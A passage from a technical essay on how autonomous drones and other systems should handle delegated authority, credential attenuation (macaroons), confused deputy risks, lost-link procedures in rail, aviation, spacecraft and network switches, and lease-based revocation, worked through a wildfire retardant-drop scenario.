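The argument for obeying the limit is that the coordinator can't tell from the air whether the limit has a good reason behind it or is an oversight. Families may be leaving the village along that track, or a ground crew may be working beside it, or the fire authority may not have thought about the wind. If most limits were oversights, strict obedience would do more harm than it prevented, and argument alone can't settle whether they are. But the fire authority can easily correct an oversight before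 take-off, by adding a right to treat a marked strip of sector C if the fire crosses the ridge, while nobody can undo dropping a load on fleeing families.

*Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) takes the same position in a design for robot fleets, where recovery from a failure may use only authority that existed before the failure. So the coordinator may not add to its grant at 14:30, and the people who drew the boundary of sector B are responsible for the consequences.

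### Passing on the same or less

The coordinator directs aircraft that carry retardant, so its right to drop is of little use until it can pass some of it on. *Attenuation* is passing on a grant with the same or narrower rights, never wider ones. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* expresses it as four conditions on a parent grant *p* and a child grant *c* made from it:

- Permissions(*c*) ⊆ Permissions(*p*)
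- Scope(*c*) ⊆ Scope(*p*)
- Budget(*c*) ≤ Remaining budget(*p*)
- End(*c*) ≤ End(*p*)

The sign ⊆ means "is contained in". A child grant may therefore cover fewer kinds of action and a smaller area, but it may not use more than the parent has left or expire after the parent does. If a drone needs something wider, the coordinator has to obtain a new grant from an authority that holds the wider right, which it can't do while the link is down.

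In the proposal's customer support example, an employee may read a case, request a summary and generate one until 8 p.m. A planning agent working on the employee's request passes a summarising agent only the rights to read and generate, and those rights expire at about 5:15.

Comparing two scopes is harder for software than comparing two end times, because whether one scope contains another depends on what they mean. The proposal gives the example of "read customer case 123", which is narrower than "read all support records", though the text alone doesn't show this. Each system therefore has to define how its scopes compare. A fleet, for example, could define places as shapes on one shared map, so that an enforcement point can use geometry to check whether the child's area lies inside the parent's.

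The four conditions, as most people would read them, allow a child grant to permit drops that its parent forbids. For example, the coordinator could pass on a drop with the same place, load and end time but leave out the requirement that a working sensor has found the ground clear. Elsewhere the proposal requires obligations to stay attached when a delegation moves, which prevents this problem if implementers apply it to every condition. The simplest rule is that a child grant copies all its parent's conditions and may only add to them.

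When one parent has several children, the budgets of all children active at the same time must not add up to more than the parent has left. The system must do this accounting *atomically*, in one step that nothing can interrupt. Otherwise, if two drones asked for loads at the same moment, the coordinator's software could look up the remaining budget twice before subtracting anything and give each drone four.

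### Restrictions that later holders cannot remove

These conditions guide an honest coordinator, but they don't stop a drone from editing a grant after receiving it. An ordinary digital signature would reveal the edit. However, if only the fire authority can sign, the coordinator can't make a narrower grant once the link is gone.

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) solved this problem for web services. A *macaroon* is a credential that any holder can restrict further without contacting the service that issued it. It relies on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key.

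Suppose an issuer has a secret root key *K* and makes a macaroon with the identifier *id*. It computes a first code, and then adds a restriction, or *caveat*, by using that code as the key for the next one:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "drops in sector B only")

The issuer gives the coordinator the identifier, the caveat and *s*₁. The coordinator can now add a caveat of its own, with no help from anyone:

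*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "at most two loads")

It sends drone 3 the identifier, both caveats and *s*₂, but keeps *s*₁ to itself. Drone 3 can add more caveats by repeating the step with *s*₂ as the key. To remove "at most two loads" it would need *s*₁, which it can't recover from *s*₂. If it deletes the caveat's text but leaves the code unchanged, the code no longer matches the remaining caveats. Whoever checks the macaroon recomputes the chain from *K* and compares the last code with the one received, then confirms that the request satisfies every caveat.

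Because all the caveats must hold, an added caveat cannot loosen an earlier one. Birgisson and colleagues illustrate this with an online forum that may use blocks 100 to 500 of a storage service until 8 May. The forum gives a user a macaroon that is valid only for block 235, from one network address, until 1 May. The new macaroon still contains the original date and range, but the later caveats are stricter, so they determine what the user can do.

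Some caveats require fresh proof from a third party, such as proof that a user is logged in to another service and belongs to a certain group. The fire authority could write its asking conditions as caveats of this kind, so that a drop near the stream is valid only with a new approval from the duty officer. If the link fails, no approval can arrive, so the drop stays forbidden even without a special rule for lost contact.

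Macaroons suit a fleet less well than a web service in one way, because checking one requires the root key, *K*. Unlike the public key that checks the fire authority's signatures, *K* can also create grants, so anyone who extracts it from a crashed drone can forge them. The fire authority could limit the damage by using a different root key for each aircraft and giving the coordinator a separate macaroon for each. It could also use the public-key version that Birgisson and colleagues outline, which is somewhat slower. They acknowledge that the only real advantages of macaroons over older credential systems built on formal logic are efficiency and ease of adoption. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) set out formal definitions of security for such schemes.

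The chain of codes records what each delegate may do but not why, a problem with credentials that Bucci and colleagues call the "intent propagation gap". If each holder rewrites the purpose for the next, "keep the fire out of the village" may reach the last drone as "treat the southern edge of B", which is useless once the fire has moved. The coordinator should copy the fire authority's own wording into every child grant and put its local instructions beside it.

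### Why authority need not carry along a chain

Attenuation sets an upper limit on what a node can pass on, but nothing passes on automatically. For example, the fire authority directs the coordinator and the coordinator directs drone 3, but drone 3 may have no right to direct drone 5.

Qin and colleagues make this explicit by splitting authority into four parts. When one robot asks another to do something, the design considers:

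- request authority, whether the first robot may ask;
- execution authority, whether the second may carry out the action;
- override authority, whether the request may displace what the second robot was doing;
- audit authority, whether the request and the action must go on record.

In one test case, a delivery robot needs a secured door opened and asks another robot that can open it. The delivery robot is allowed to ask, and the second robot is allowed to open the door. The request can't displace the second robot's existing work, and the exchange is logged. The second robot acts under its own policy throughout and may refuse.

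A right to ask does not pass through an intermediary. If robot A may ask B for one thing and B may ask C for another, that gives A no right to ask C. Qin and colleagues accept a chain of requests only if every link would be acceptable by itself. In the fire, drone 3's enforcement point therefore has to check that the order came from the coordinator and that the coordinator's grant covers it. Drone 3 should not obey drone 5 merely because the fire authority trusts the coordinator and the coordinator trusts drone 5.

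The evidence for the design comes from a simulation with four robots. Qin and colleagues ran five scenarios 20 times under each of three architectures, 300 runs in all, and reported fewer authority conflicts and policy violations with their own design. They also built the two rival architectures, which were simplified types rather than copies of published systems. Messages in the simulation could arrive late but were never lost, so the results don't show what happens when a link fails.

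### The confused deputy

A node can also misuse a right that it properly holds, by using it on behalf of someone who lacks it. This problem gets its name from a "nearly true" story in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler that wrote usage statistics to a file in its own directory, so the staff gave the compiler permission to write to any file there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the billing information was lost.

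The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, and no way to indicate which it was using. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more. Hardy's preferred remedy is a *capability*, a single object that both identifies a resource and confers the right to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user who had no capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one, even if they knew the file's name.

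The coordinator could make the same mistake as the compiler. Suppose drone 6 is only allowed to observe, but a software fault makes it send the message "release one load here" with a position in sector B. If the coordinator forwards this to drone 2 as its own order, drone 2's enforcement point will find a valid grant and a permitted place, and drone 2 will release the load, even though drone 6 had no right to cause a drop. The coordinator should either require a grant for the drop along with the request, which drone 6 can't supply, or treat the message as a report of fire and decide for itself whether to order a drop.

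Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, prove that checking the sender's name against a list is fundamentally different from requiring the sender to hand over a capability. They also give what they describe as the first formal definition, in terms of programs, of being free from confused deputy attacks. A fleet may reasonably use both approaches, since anyone who holds a macaroon can use it unless a caveat restricts who can. The coordinator should add a caveat that names the drone.

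Rights from different grants can cause similar trouble when a node combines them. Some combinations are harmless. For example, a drone might need a landowner's permission to take off from a field and the fire authority's permission to observe the fire. But suppose a power company also lets the fleet enter sector F, outside the fire area, to photograph its cables. A system that checks separately whether the drone may drop retardant and whether it may enter sector F might allow a drop on the cables, which neither the company nor the fire authority agreed to. Bucci and colleagues blame such failures on systems that never evaluate a delegate's grants together. A simple precaution for the drones is to require a single grant that covers the drop's action, place, time and conditions.

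### Two loads each

Suppose that at 14:22, two minutes after the link fails, the coordinator decides to divide the fleet's four loads between drones 2 and 3. No drone has dropped a load yet. The coordinator can still contact both drones, but smoke and a ridge will soon cut them off from it and from each other.

| | Coordinator's grant | Passed to drone 2 | Passed to drone 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Observe; drop retardant | Drop retardant | Drop retardant |
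| Where | Drops in sector B | Northern half of B | Southern half of B |
| Loads | Four left | Two | Two |
| Ground | Working sensor finds no person | Same | Same |
| End | 14:38 | 14:38 | 14:34 |
| Passing on | Once | No | No |

Each child grant lies within its parent, and together they allocate all four loads. The limit now holds without any further messages. If drone 2 drops *x* loads and drone 3 drops *y*, their own enforcement points ensure that *x* ≤ 2 and *y* ≤ 2, so *x* + *y* ≤ 4. If the coordinator had instead told both drones "four loads between you", each would have needed a count of the other's drops. If they lost contact, they would have had to stop or risk dropping eight loads in total.

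Macaroons can protect every line of this table except the division of loads between drones. Drone 3 can verify that its two loads fall within a parent grant of four, and it can't remove the caveat that limits it to two. But it can't check what drone 2 received, so a faulty coordinator could give both aircraft four loads, and each grant would be valid on its own. The limit on the total therefore has to be enforced where the coordinator issues the grants. A component that the coordinator's planner cannot alter should subtract two loads from the remaining total before it releases each child grant, just as a drone should update its load counter before it opens the valve.

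The fire authority could avoid relying on the coordinator by assigning the loads itself before take-off, two to each aircraft. But it would then have to guess, before anyone had seen the fire, which two drones would be in the right place.

Splitting the budget can also waste part of it. If drone 3 hits a tree with both loads unspent, drone 2 still has only its own two. The coordinator can't reassign drone 3's loads, because when drone 3 goes silent, the coordinator can't tell whether it has crashed or is working normally behind the ridge. Waiting until drone 3's grant ends at 14:34 doesn't help, since drone 3 might have dropped both loads at 14:33. The coordinator can give those loads to another aircraft only after drone 3 reports how many it has used and gives up the rest.

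## How pre-authorised actions continue without a link

By 14:24 the ridge has cut drones 2 and 3 off from both the coordinator and the fire authority. Each drone holds a grant to drop two loads over its half of sector B. A drop under that grant is a *pre-authorised action* because the drone already has approval and needs no more when it acts. But the drone can use the grant behind the ridge only if it also carries everything its enforcement point needs to apply the grant.

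### What the aircraft must carry

The grant has to be on board, complete and verified before the link is lost. Drone 3 should verify it on receipt at 14:22, while it can still ask the coordinator for another copy. If it waited until its first drop and then found the message damaged, it would not be authorised to release its load.

The clock is more likely to cause trouble after a fault than in normal running. A quartz oscillator with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by 24 milliseconds in 20 minutes, which makes no practical difference to a deadline of 14:38. But a computer that loses the time during a restart may resume with an earlier one and treat an expired grant as valid. An enforcement point that can't establish the time after a restart should refuse every drop until a trusted source sets its clock.

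A drone may lose its position fix along with the link, since the jamming or terrain that blocks a radio may also block satellite navigation. It can then estimate its position from its last fix and its measured motion, but the error grows over time. If the true position may be anywhere within *e* metres of the estimate, the enforcement point should allow a drop only where the whole circle of radius *e* around the estimate lies inside the permitted area. Suppose the error starts at 10 metres and grows by 10 metres a minute. After about five minutes, the drone can no longer treat a strip of hillside 60 metres inside the boundary, because it can't show that it meets the terms of the grant, even though those terms haven't changed.

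Each drone also needs a way to check each of the other conditions. The fleet must stop if a crewed aircraft enters sector B, so each drone needs a receiver for the position signals that crewed aircraft broadcast. The receiver would not detect a helicopter that broadcasts nothing, and the fire authority has to know this when it writes the condition into the grant.

Someone also has to decide beforehand how the node should handle each action if the link is lost. The node can *continue* the action within its grant, *hold* it until somebody answers, *return* along an agreed route, or *stop* the action. A single response for the whole aircraft would be too crude, because an aircraft without a link must not make a drop that needs an officer's approval, but it has no reason to switch off its camera.

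| Action | Response to link loss | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Observe sectors A to D | Continue until 16:00 | The pictures will be useful once the link returns |
| Drop in sector B | Continue until the grant ends | The fire authority agreed to these drops, and the fire grows during any wait |
| Drop within 100 metres of the stream | Hold | The duty officer wanted to decide each one |
| Drop after the clock or the detector fails | Stop | The enforcement point can't check the grant's conditions |
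| Fly with no permitted task left | Return | The aircraft has no reason to stay and a limited battery |

The last row exposes a gap in the fire grant, which gives no route home.

### From 14:20 to 14:38

Suppose each aircraft treats a minute without any message from the fire authority as link loss. The table shows the status of the right to drop until that right expires.

| Time | Event | Effect on the right to drop |
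|---|---|---|
| 14:20 | The link fails | None, and no aircraft has detected the failure |
| 14:21 | A minute of silence ends | Drops near the stream go on hold |
| 14:22 | The coordinator passes on its four loads | Drones 2 and 3 may each drop two |
| 14:23 | The renewal fails to arrive | The end stays at 14:38 |
| 14:25 | Drone 2 proposes a drop, and its detector reports "unable to tell" | Refused |
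| 14:26 | The fire authority orders a halt in the northern half of B | None, because the order does not arrive |
| 14:27 | The smoke thins, and the detector reports "no person" | Drone 2 drops a load and has one left |
| 14:29 | Drone 2 proposes a drop 80 metres from the stream | Refused |
| 14:30 | The wind turns, and the fire enters sector C | None, since sector C is still outside the grant |
| 14:34 | Drone 3's grant ends with one load unused | Drone 3 may only observe |
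| 14:38 | Drone 2's grant and the coordinator's lease end | No aircraft may drop |

No rights change at 14:21, but the planners stop sending the duty officer questions that nobody will answer and instead choose targets away from the stream. The refusal at 14:25 comes from the rewritten ground condition.

At 14:26 the fire authority transmits an order to stop dropping in the northern half of sector B, because it has decided to send a ground crew up a track there. Drone 2 has no link and does not receive the order. A minute later it checks that its grant is valid, the place is permitted, its load is unused and the hillside is empty. All four checks are correct, but the load lands on the track that the crew was about to use.

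Engineers in other fields met this problem long before anyone flew drones at fires, and they settled on noticeably different responses.

### Trains: a limit of distance and a limit of silence

The European Train Control System (ETCS) is a signalling standard. At its level 2, a trackside computer called the radio block centre sends each train a *movement authority*, which is permission to run as far as a stated point. The ERTMS Users Group's engineering guideline *Overall ETCS* (2024) recommends that the centre first check whether another train holds an authority for the same stretch and has not yet left it. The train's own computer supervises the end point and applies the brakes if the driver does not, so the limit holds without a radio link.

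The second limit is the longest time a train may go without a safe message from the centre before it reacts. It appears as *T_NVCONTACT* in the register of railway infrastructure kept by the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA). According to ERA's *Degraded situations (DEG)*, part of a handbook for drivers, the reaction can be a trip (a forced emergency stop), a service brake application (ordinary braking), or nothing at all. Each country chooses one. DB Netz (2022), which then ran Germany's main rail network, chose 40 seconds and service braking. Its timer counts from the moment the centre created the last message, so a message that takes ten seconds to arrive gives the train only 30 more.

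If a German train is travelling at 200 km/h with five kilometres of movement authority left when the radio fails, it covers about 2.2 kilometres before the 40 seconds run out. If it then slows at 0.7 metres per second squared, it stops after another 2.2 kilometres, almost 600 metres short of the point it had permission to reach. According to ERA, the brakes release when the train is at a standstill or when a new consistent message arrives. If the train has no new authority by the time it stops, its computer shortens the old authority to end where the train stands, and the driver needs the signaller's permission to go further. On German level 2 lines, a train moving on the responsibility of staff, without the usual supervision from the centre, may travel at no more than 40 km/h.

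The movement authority is a maximum, and the national setting determines whether a train that has lost its link may use all of it. With "no reaction", the train may run to the end of its authority. With either kind of braking, it loses the unused part, even though the track ahead may still be empty. A separate timer can also shorten the authority. ERA's *Section timer* describes how a section of the route stops being available when its timer reaches a value set by the trackside equipment.

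Some silence is harmless because planners expect it. ERA defines a *Radio hole* as a mapped area where reliable radio contact is impossible, and the reaction to a timeout applies only outside such areas. The fire authority could likewise map the radio shadow behind the ridge, where a drone falling silent is much less cause for alarm than in the open.

Every message from the centre resets the timer, even if an earlier message was lost. If the centre sends a shortened authority that gets lost, and a routine message arrives a few seconds later, the timer restarts at 40 seconds while the train still holds its old, longer authority. To avoid this, the ERTMS Users Group recommends that the centre send nothing except safety messages until the train acknowledges the change. If the change keeps getting lost, the timer will eventually run out and, if it is set to trigger braking, stop the train. The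 fire authority should likewise stop renewing leases while it waits for an aircraft to acknowledge a new limit, because the aircraft could receive a renewal without having received the limit.

The guideline also describes how a train that stops and waits can get stuck. The train requests more authority from the centre, and stored settings determine whether it repeats the request. If repetition is off and the only request gets lost, the train waits for a reply to a message the centre never received, while the centre may be waiting for a request before it sends an authority. A rule to stop and wait therefore needs to include an instruction to keep repeating the request.

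### Aircraft: a route that other people know

A train that loses its link can stop where it is, because the signalling keeps other trains off that stretch of track. An aircraft has to keep moving or come down, and nearby pilots need to know where it will go. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, defines a lost-link procedure in its glossary as a set of preprogrammed or predetermined measures that keep the flight safe when the link fails.

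A notice to air traffic controllers, the FAA's *UAS Lost Link*, sets out what such a procedure should contain at a minimum:

- the route the aircraft will fly and the points where it will circle
- its altitudes
- how the people involved will communicate
- the places where the flight will end if recovery is not feasible

According to its records, the FAA cancelled its notice *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016) in April 2017 and moved the text into its standing order for controllers. Under another FAA order, *14 CFR Part 91, UAS Operations*, lost-link procedures will differ by aircraft type, but each must appear in the operator's certificate, where controllers can consult it in its simplest form.

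A drone that loses its link in flight transmits the code 7400 if it has a suitable transponder (FAA, 2023), so controllers can see on their screens which aircraft is no longer receiving commands. They can then look up its filed route and move other traffic out of the way. If the drone departs from that route, the 2016 notice refers controllers to the emergency chapter of their manual.

Controllers cannot redirect a drone that has lost its link, so this system informs everyone except the aircraft. Controllers can then redirect the surrounding traffic, provided that the drone does what its operator filed. The planner should therefore have less freedom on the way home than it had over sector B. If it found a shorter route at 14:38 and flew it, it might save some battery, but the aircraft would be where nobody expected it.

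For the fire fleet, a filed route would supply the missing part of the grant. The route has to avoid the village and suit an aircraft that still carries retardant, because drone 3 goes home with one load that it is no longer allowed to drop. It also needs a last resort, because the FAA glossary requires flight termination (deliberately ending the flight) if nobody can re-establish the link. Over a wildfire, the drone might come down on ground that has already burned, at a point the fire authority picked before take-off.

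### Spacecraft: drop the plan or keep running it

Long silences are normal for a distant spacecraft. A command sent to Voyager 1 takes most of a day to arrive, and operators may have nothing to send for weeks. A *command-loss timer* gives the spacecraft a way to distinguish, roughly, between ordinary silence and a broken radio. The timer restarts whenever a valid command arrives from the ground. If it runs out, the onboard software treats the silence as a fault on the spacecraft and tries to restore reception, for instance by switching to a spare receiver or pointing an antenna at Earth.

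The timer can't distinguish a failed receiver from a ground team that forgot to send a command, so operators must send one before the deadline even when they have no other reason to. It still makes sense for the software to respond as if the onboard receiver has failed, because that is the only part of the link it can repair.

Operators also load a *stored sequence* before any failure occurs. This is a timed list of instructions that the spacecraft carries out on its own. Whether the list should keep running after a fault depends on the mission. NASA's *Fault Protection*, an engineering practice guide, describes a general response called safing, which both system and subsystem fault protection can trigger. Safing ends the normal stored sequence and powers off nonessential equipment. With some exceptions, it puts the hardware in a safe state and leaves the spacecraft with one channel for receiving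 commands and one for transmitting to Earth.

The *Voyager 30 Year Plan* describes a baseline sequence that runs continuously from the spacecraft's memory and controls the collection and return of most of its science data. This sequence is also the foundation for returning data if the spacecraft permanently loses the ability to receive commands. While it runs, separate fault-protection routines monitor selected subsystems and respond when one goes outside its limits.

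Both choices make sense for the faults they address. Safing suits a fault that engineers on the ground may be able to diagnose, because the spacecraft gives up some observations to stay in a condition they can repair. If Voyager could never hear from Earth again, waiting for instructions would end the mission. Carrying on also poses unusually little risk there, because a probe beyond the planets is very unlikely to hit anyone. It is much harder to justify letting a drone carrying retardant continue indefinitely, since people may walk underneath it.

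### Switches: keep the rules or go back to ordinary switching

An OpenFlow switch that loses its controller still receives packets and must handle each one within microseconds. Under the *OpenFlow spec v1.3.2*, as restated in Packt's *Connection interruption procedures*, a switch that has lost every configured controller must immediately enter one of two modes, depending on how its maker or owner set it up.

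In *fail-secure* mode, the switch keeps forwarding traffic by the rules it already has and drops only the packets and messages meant for the controllers. Rules with a time limit still expire, so some traffic may lose its path if the connection stays down. In *fail-standalone* mode, the switch stops using the controller's rules and works like an ordinary Ethernet switch, learning which machines are behind which port.

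In the earlier example, one rule forwards all traffic to a server and a higher-priority rule drops traffic from a suspect machine. If the link to the controller fails, a fail-secure switch keeps dropping the suspect machine's packets, but a fail-standalone switch may well deliver them. Without any new instruction, the fail-standalone switch has started making decisions that belonged to the controller while the link was up.

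Open vSwitch, a widely used software switch, runs in standalone mode by default. Tintel, a developer who added the mode setting to one package of the software, noted that in this mode the switch allows all traffic when it can't reach its controller, and called this a possible security hazard.

The default also caused faults in OpenStack, a system for running cloud computing services. Mlnarik, in *Missing secure fail mode on physical bridges*, traced intermittent disruption to a controller that restarted too slowly under heavy load. The switch tried to connect for 15 seconds, then gave up and failed over, and the disruption always followed the log entry for the failover. Mlnarik (2016), in *Set secure fail mode for physical bridges*, fixed the problem by choosing secure mode, which keeps the existing rules, whereas the default clears them.

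The fix then produced the opposite fault. Karis (2016) reported a complete loss of network connectivity after a controller reboot and blamed the change to secure mode. One likely explanation is that the reboot also emptied the switch's table, leaving no old rules to apply. This would also reconcile the seemingly conflicting accounts of Tintel, who describes secure mode as dropping all traffic, and Mlnarik, who says it preserves the rules. The switch would keep applying any rules in its table and drop all traffic if the table were empty. Drone 3 would likewise have had no grant to act on if it had gone behind the ridge at 14:21, a minute before the coordinator issued it.

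Switches also differ in how long they wait before changing mode. Juniper Networks' *OpenFlow Virtual Switch Connection to Controller Overview* describes switches that send a test message every 10 seconds when the line is quiet and treat the connection as lost after 120 seconds without a reply. They then try to reconnect for another 10 seconds before changing mode. A longer wait keeps a switch from changing its behaviour over every brief fault. In standalone mode, it also delays when the suspect's packets start getting through. The delay matters less in secure mode, because the switch handles known traffic the same way before and after the change.

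### Too little authority on board, and a great deal

In August 2025 the US Navy was testing unmanned boats off California when Starlink, the satellite network owned by SpaceX, failed worldwide. Two dozen boats drifted, and operations stopped for almost an hour. The Air Force Times account is based on internal Navy documents reviewed by Reuters and one person familiar with the matter. TechRadar's *A Starlink outage left dozens of unmanned US Navy vessels stranded* reports that the Navy and SpaceX declined to comment. This is fairly good evidence that the boats lost contact and the test stopped, but it doesn't establish whether the boats lacked the right to carry on, lacked the ability, or followed a stated response to stop.

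TechRadar reports that Starlink had also struggled to carry the traffic from many craft in Navy tests that April, and that the tests had trouble with other radios and a Viasat network system. A second link would help only if it did not fail under the same load.

In a test, stopping was probably a good choice, since an hour's delay does little harm and people could collect the boats. But a boat without power drifts with the current, possibly into a shipping lane, so a stated response of "stop" should include holding position if the vessel can do so. In a conflict, stopping would also show an enemy that jamming one network is enough to immobilise the whole group.

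Two reported cases from the war in Ukraine involve far more authority on board. In November 2025 a Ukrainian drone reportedly lost its link and completed a strike on a target that a human had already chosen. Russian V2U drones of late 2025 reportedly carried no communications hardware, which would have fixed all their authority at launch. Both reports deserve less confidence than the Navy case because each side in the war has reasons to exaggerate what its own weapons or its enemy's can do. The V2U claim is easier to check, since anyone who recovers a drone can look for a radio, but a few recovered drones would not show how all of them were built. An inspection also could not show what limits the people who launched the drones believed they had set.

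If the Ukrainian account is accurate, a human had already granted the authority to strike, and the link failure did not add a new target. US weapons policy similarly limits some systems to targets that an authorised operator selected beforehand. But once the link failed, the operator could no longer call off the strike if civilians arrived or the people at the target surrendered. The V2U, as described, has no link, so nobody could have called off its strike at any point in the flight. Commanders of such a drone have to foresee at launch everything that would make them change their minds.

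Without a link, the Navy boats could do nothing useful, while the V2U as described could do everything it was built for and no one could stop it. More authority on board makes a system harder to disable by jamming, but it also reduces the chance to correct a mistake. How much of that chance a commander can reasonably give up depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Voyager's engineers could give up nearly all of it, but people launching weapons near civilians can give up very little.

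### What a cut-off node can check, and what it can't

The order that failed to reach drone 2 at 14:26 contained the kind of information that a better sensor or clock could not have supplied.

| Condition | Can drone 2 check it alone? | Means, or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The grant is genuine and has not ended | Yes | Keys and codes stored on board; its own clock |
| The target is in its half of sector B | Yes, while the position error is small | Satellite receiver or measured motion |
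| It has a load left to drop | Yes | Its own counter |
| The ground below is clear now | In part | A detector that smoke can defeat |
| The fleet stays within four loads | Yes, because of the split at 14:22 | Its own share of two |
| An officer approves a drop near the stream | No | The answer has to come from outside |
| A ground crew is on its way | No | The crew is out of the detector's range |
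| The fire authority still wants the drops | No | The decision exists only at headquarters |

Without a link, a node can check only what is in its own memory and what its instruments can reach, so it can't check a decision made elsewhere after the last message arrived. Splitting the fleet's loads in advance turned one condition that depended on such decisions into one that a node could check for itself, and careful design can often do the same for others. It can't do so for a changed order, because the new order didn't exist when the link was up.

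The drone can treat silence as consent to continue only while the link works. Suppose the link delivers 99 per cent of messages. The drone would then have a one per cent chance of receiving nothing if the fire authority had sent a halt, and would certainly receive nothing if it had not. Silence is therefore 100 times as likely when the order stands as when it has been halted. Once the link has failed, the drone receives nothing in either case, so the ratio falls to one and silence is no evidence of whether the order stands.

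Meanwhile the chance of a changed order keeps growing. If the fire authority changes its orders at random, once an hour on average, the probability that it has done so within *t* minutes is

*P*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*t*/60)

The risk is about 8 per cent five minutes after the cut and 26 per cent after 18 minutes, at 14:38. A shorter lease would lower the second figure but would ground the fleet sooner whenever the radio failed. Real changes of plan cluster around events such as the wind turning at 14:30, so the risk during a fire is probably lower than these figures at first and then much higher.

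A train without a radio link can't check whether the signaller has changed the plan, so the equipment on the ground has to allow for the train still moving under the old one. The ERTMS Users Group wants the logic that withdraws a route to take account of the radio timeout and the delay before a train without a link reacts. This is possible because the time the train will run on before its brakes apply is known.

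The fire authority also knows when its own lease ends. At 14:26 it could not reach drone 2, but its records showed that drops in sector B might continue until 14:38. It could have sent the crew by another track or kept them at the edge of the sector for 12 minutes.

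## How authority expires, is recalled and is restored

At 14:26 the fire authority recalled the right to drop in the northern half of sector B, but the message did not reach drone 2, which dropped a load there at 14:27. *Revocation*, recalling a right before it expires, works only if the message arrives. The designer of a drone that can lose its link therefore has to choose whether, while the link is down, the drone keeps using rights that may have been recalled or stops using rights that are probably still valid.

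### What the impossibility proof covers

The CAP theorem shows that any system on a broken network faces a similar choice, between giving current answers and answering every request. *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (Gilbert and Lynch, 2002) gives the proof. Suppose a network is divided into two groups and every message between them is lost. Somebody in one group writes a new value, and then somebody in the other group asks for the value. The second group has received the same messages as it would have if nobody had written anything, so it must give the same reply, which is the old value. In the fire, the write is the halt order of 14:26, and the request is drone 2's check on whether it may drop.

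Gilbert and Lynch prove in a second theorem that the result still holds when every node has a clock and each message either arrives within a known time or never arrives. But clocks let a node notice that a reply is overdue, so a system can promise current answers whenever all messages arrive and stale ones only when some are lost. Gilbert and Lynch show that no system can promise this without clocks.

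The parallel is close for the question of whether the fire authority still wants this drop, but all wrong answers count equally in the theorem. When a drone has to decide whether it still has the right to drop, wrongly deciding that it does may hurt someone, which is worse than wasting a load through a wrong refusal. A drone that refuses every drop once it loses contact would fail the theorem's test because some of its refusals would be wrong, but a cautious fire authority might still be satisfied with it.

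The effects of a network break are also harder to repair on a hillside than in a database. Gilbert and Lynch propose a weaker guarantee, *Delayed-t consistency*, which permits stale answers during a break. Once the network has delivered every message for longer than a time *t*, later requests must reflect what happened before that interval. This is good enough for a web page, since the next visitor sees the right version, but making the records agree doesn't remove retardant that is already on the track.

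### Leases and their arithmetic

The usual compromise is the lease, which Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed in *Leases* for computers that keep copies of files from a central server. In their example, a workstation fetches a program file with a ten-second lease and can reuse its copy without asking the server until the lease ends. If someone wants to install a new version, the server asks every leaseholder for approval and makes the change only when each one has agreed or its lease has run out. A workstation that has lost its connection can therefore delay the change by at most ten seconds.

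The theorem still applies to this scheme. No workstation uses an outdated copy, but the person installing the new version has to wait, so the system gives up prompt answers to writes. A lease moves the waiting from the node to the authority. If the fire authority followed the same rule, it would keep the ground crew off the track until drone 2 acknowledged the halt or the lease ended at 14:38.

A later version of the Andrew file system did the opposite. Workstations could rely on their copies, with no time limit, until the server notified them of a change. If the server could not reach a workstation, it let the change go ahead, and that workstation might use the old copy until its next routine check, up to ten minutes later. Sending the crew up the track at 14:26 would be a similar choice.

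The cost of a lease is easy to calculate. Let *T* be its length, *R* the interval between renewals and *ε* the largest clock error:

Longest survival of a recalled right = *T* + *ε*

Longest outage that is sure to interrupt nothing = *T* − *R*

The fire authority's lease lasts 20 minutes and is renewed every five. In the worst case for a recall, the authority renews the lease, the link fails, and a moment later the authority decides to recall the right. The right then lasts for 20 minutes plus the clock error. In the worst case for an outage, the link fails just before a renewal, when 15 minutes remain, so an outage under 15 minutes interrupts nothing if the authority renews as soon as contact returns. If it waits for its next five-minute mark, only outages under ten minutes are certain to interrupt nothing.

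The actual outage fell between these extremes. The link failed two minutes after a renewal, when the right had 18 minutes left to run. The halt came six minutes later, so the recalled right stayed in force for another 12 minutes.

Only some clock errors are dangerous. If the drone's clock runs slow, or the clock at headquarters runs fast, headquarters may believe that a right has ended while the drone is still using it. The opposite errors merely end the drone's right early. Gray and Cheriton also subtract the time a lease spends in transit:

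Usable term = max(0, term − delivery time − clock allowance)

If delivery takes two seconds and one more is allowed for clock error, a 20-minute lease loses three seconds of usable time, which hardly matters. A three-second lease would leave the drone no usable time, yet the authority would still have to wait for it to expire before every change, so no lease at all is better than a very short one.

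Ignoring clock error, other lengths work out as follows:

| Lease | Renewed every | A recalled right may survive | Harmless outage | Renewals an hour, seven aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 60 minutes | Under 55 minutes | 84 |
| 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | Under 15 minutes | 84 |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | Under 5 minutes | 84 |
| 6 minutes | 1 minute | 6 minutes | Under 5 minutes | 420 |
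| 2 minutes | 30 seconds | 2 minutes | Under 90 seconds | 840 |

More frequent renewals narrow the gap between the longest harmless outage and the longest time a recalled right can stay in force, but the first is always shorter. A ten-minute lease would have ended at 14:28, a minute too late to prevent drone 2's drop. A six-minute lease renewed every minute would have ended by 14:26 and prevented that drop, but it would also have prevented every useful drop for the rest of the outage.

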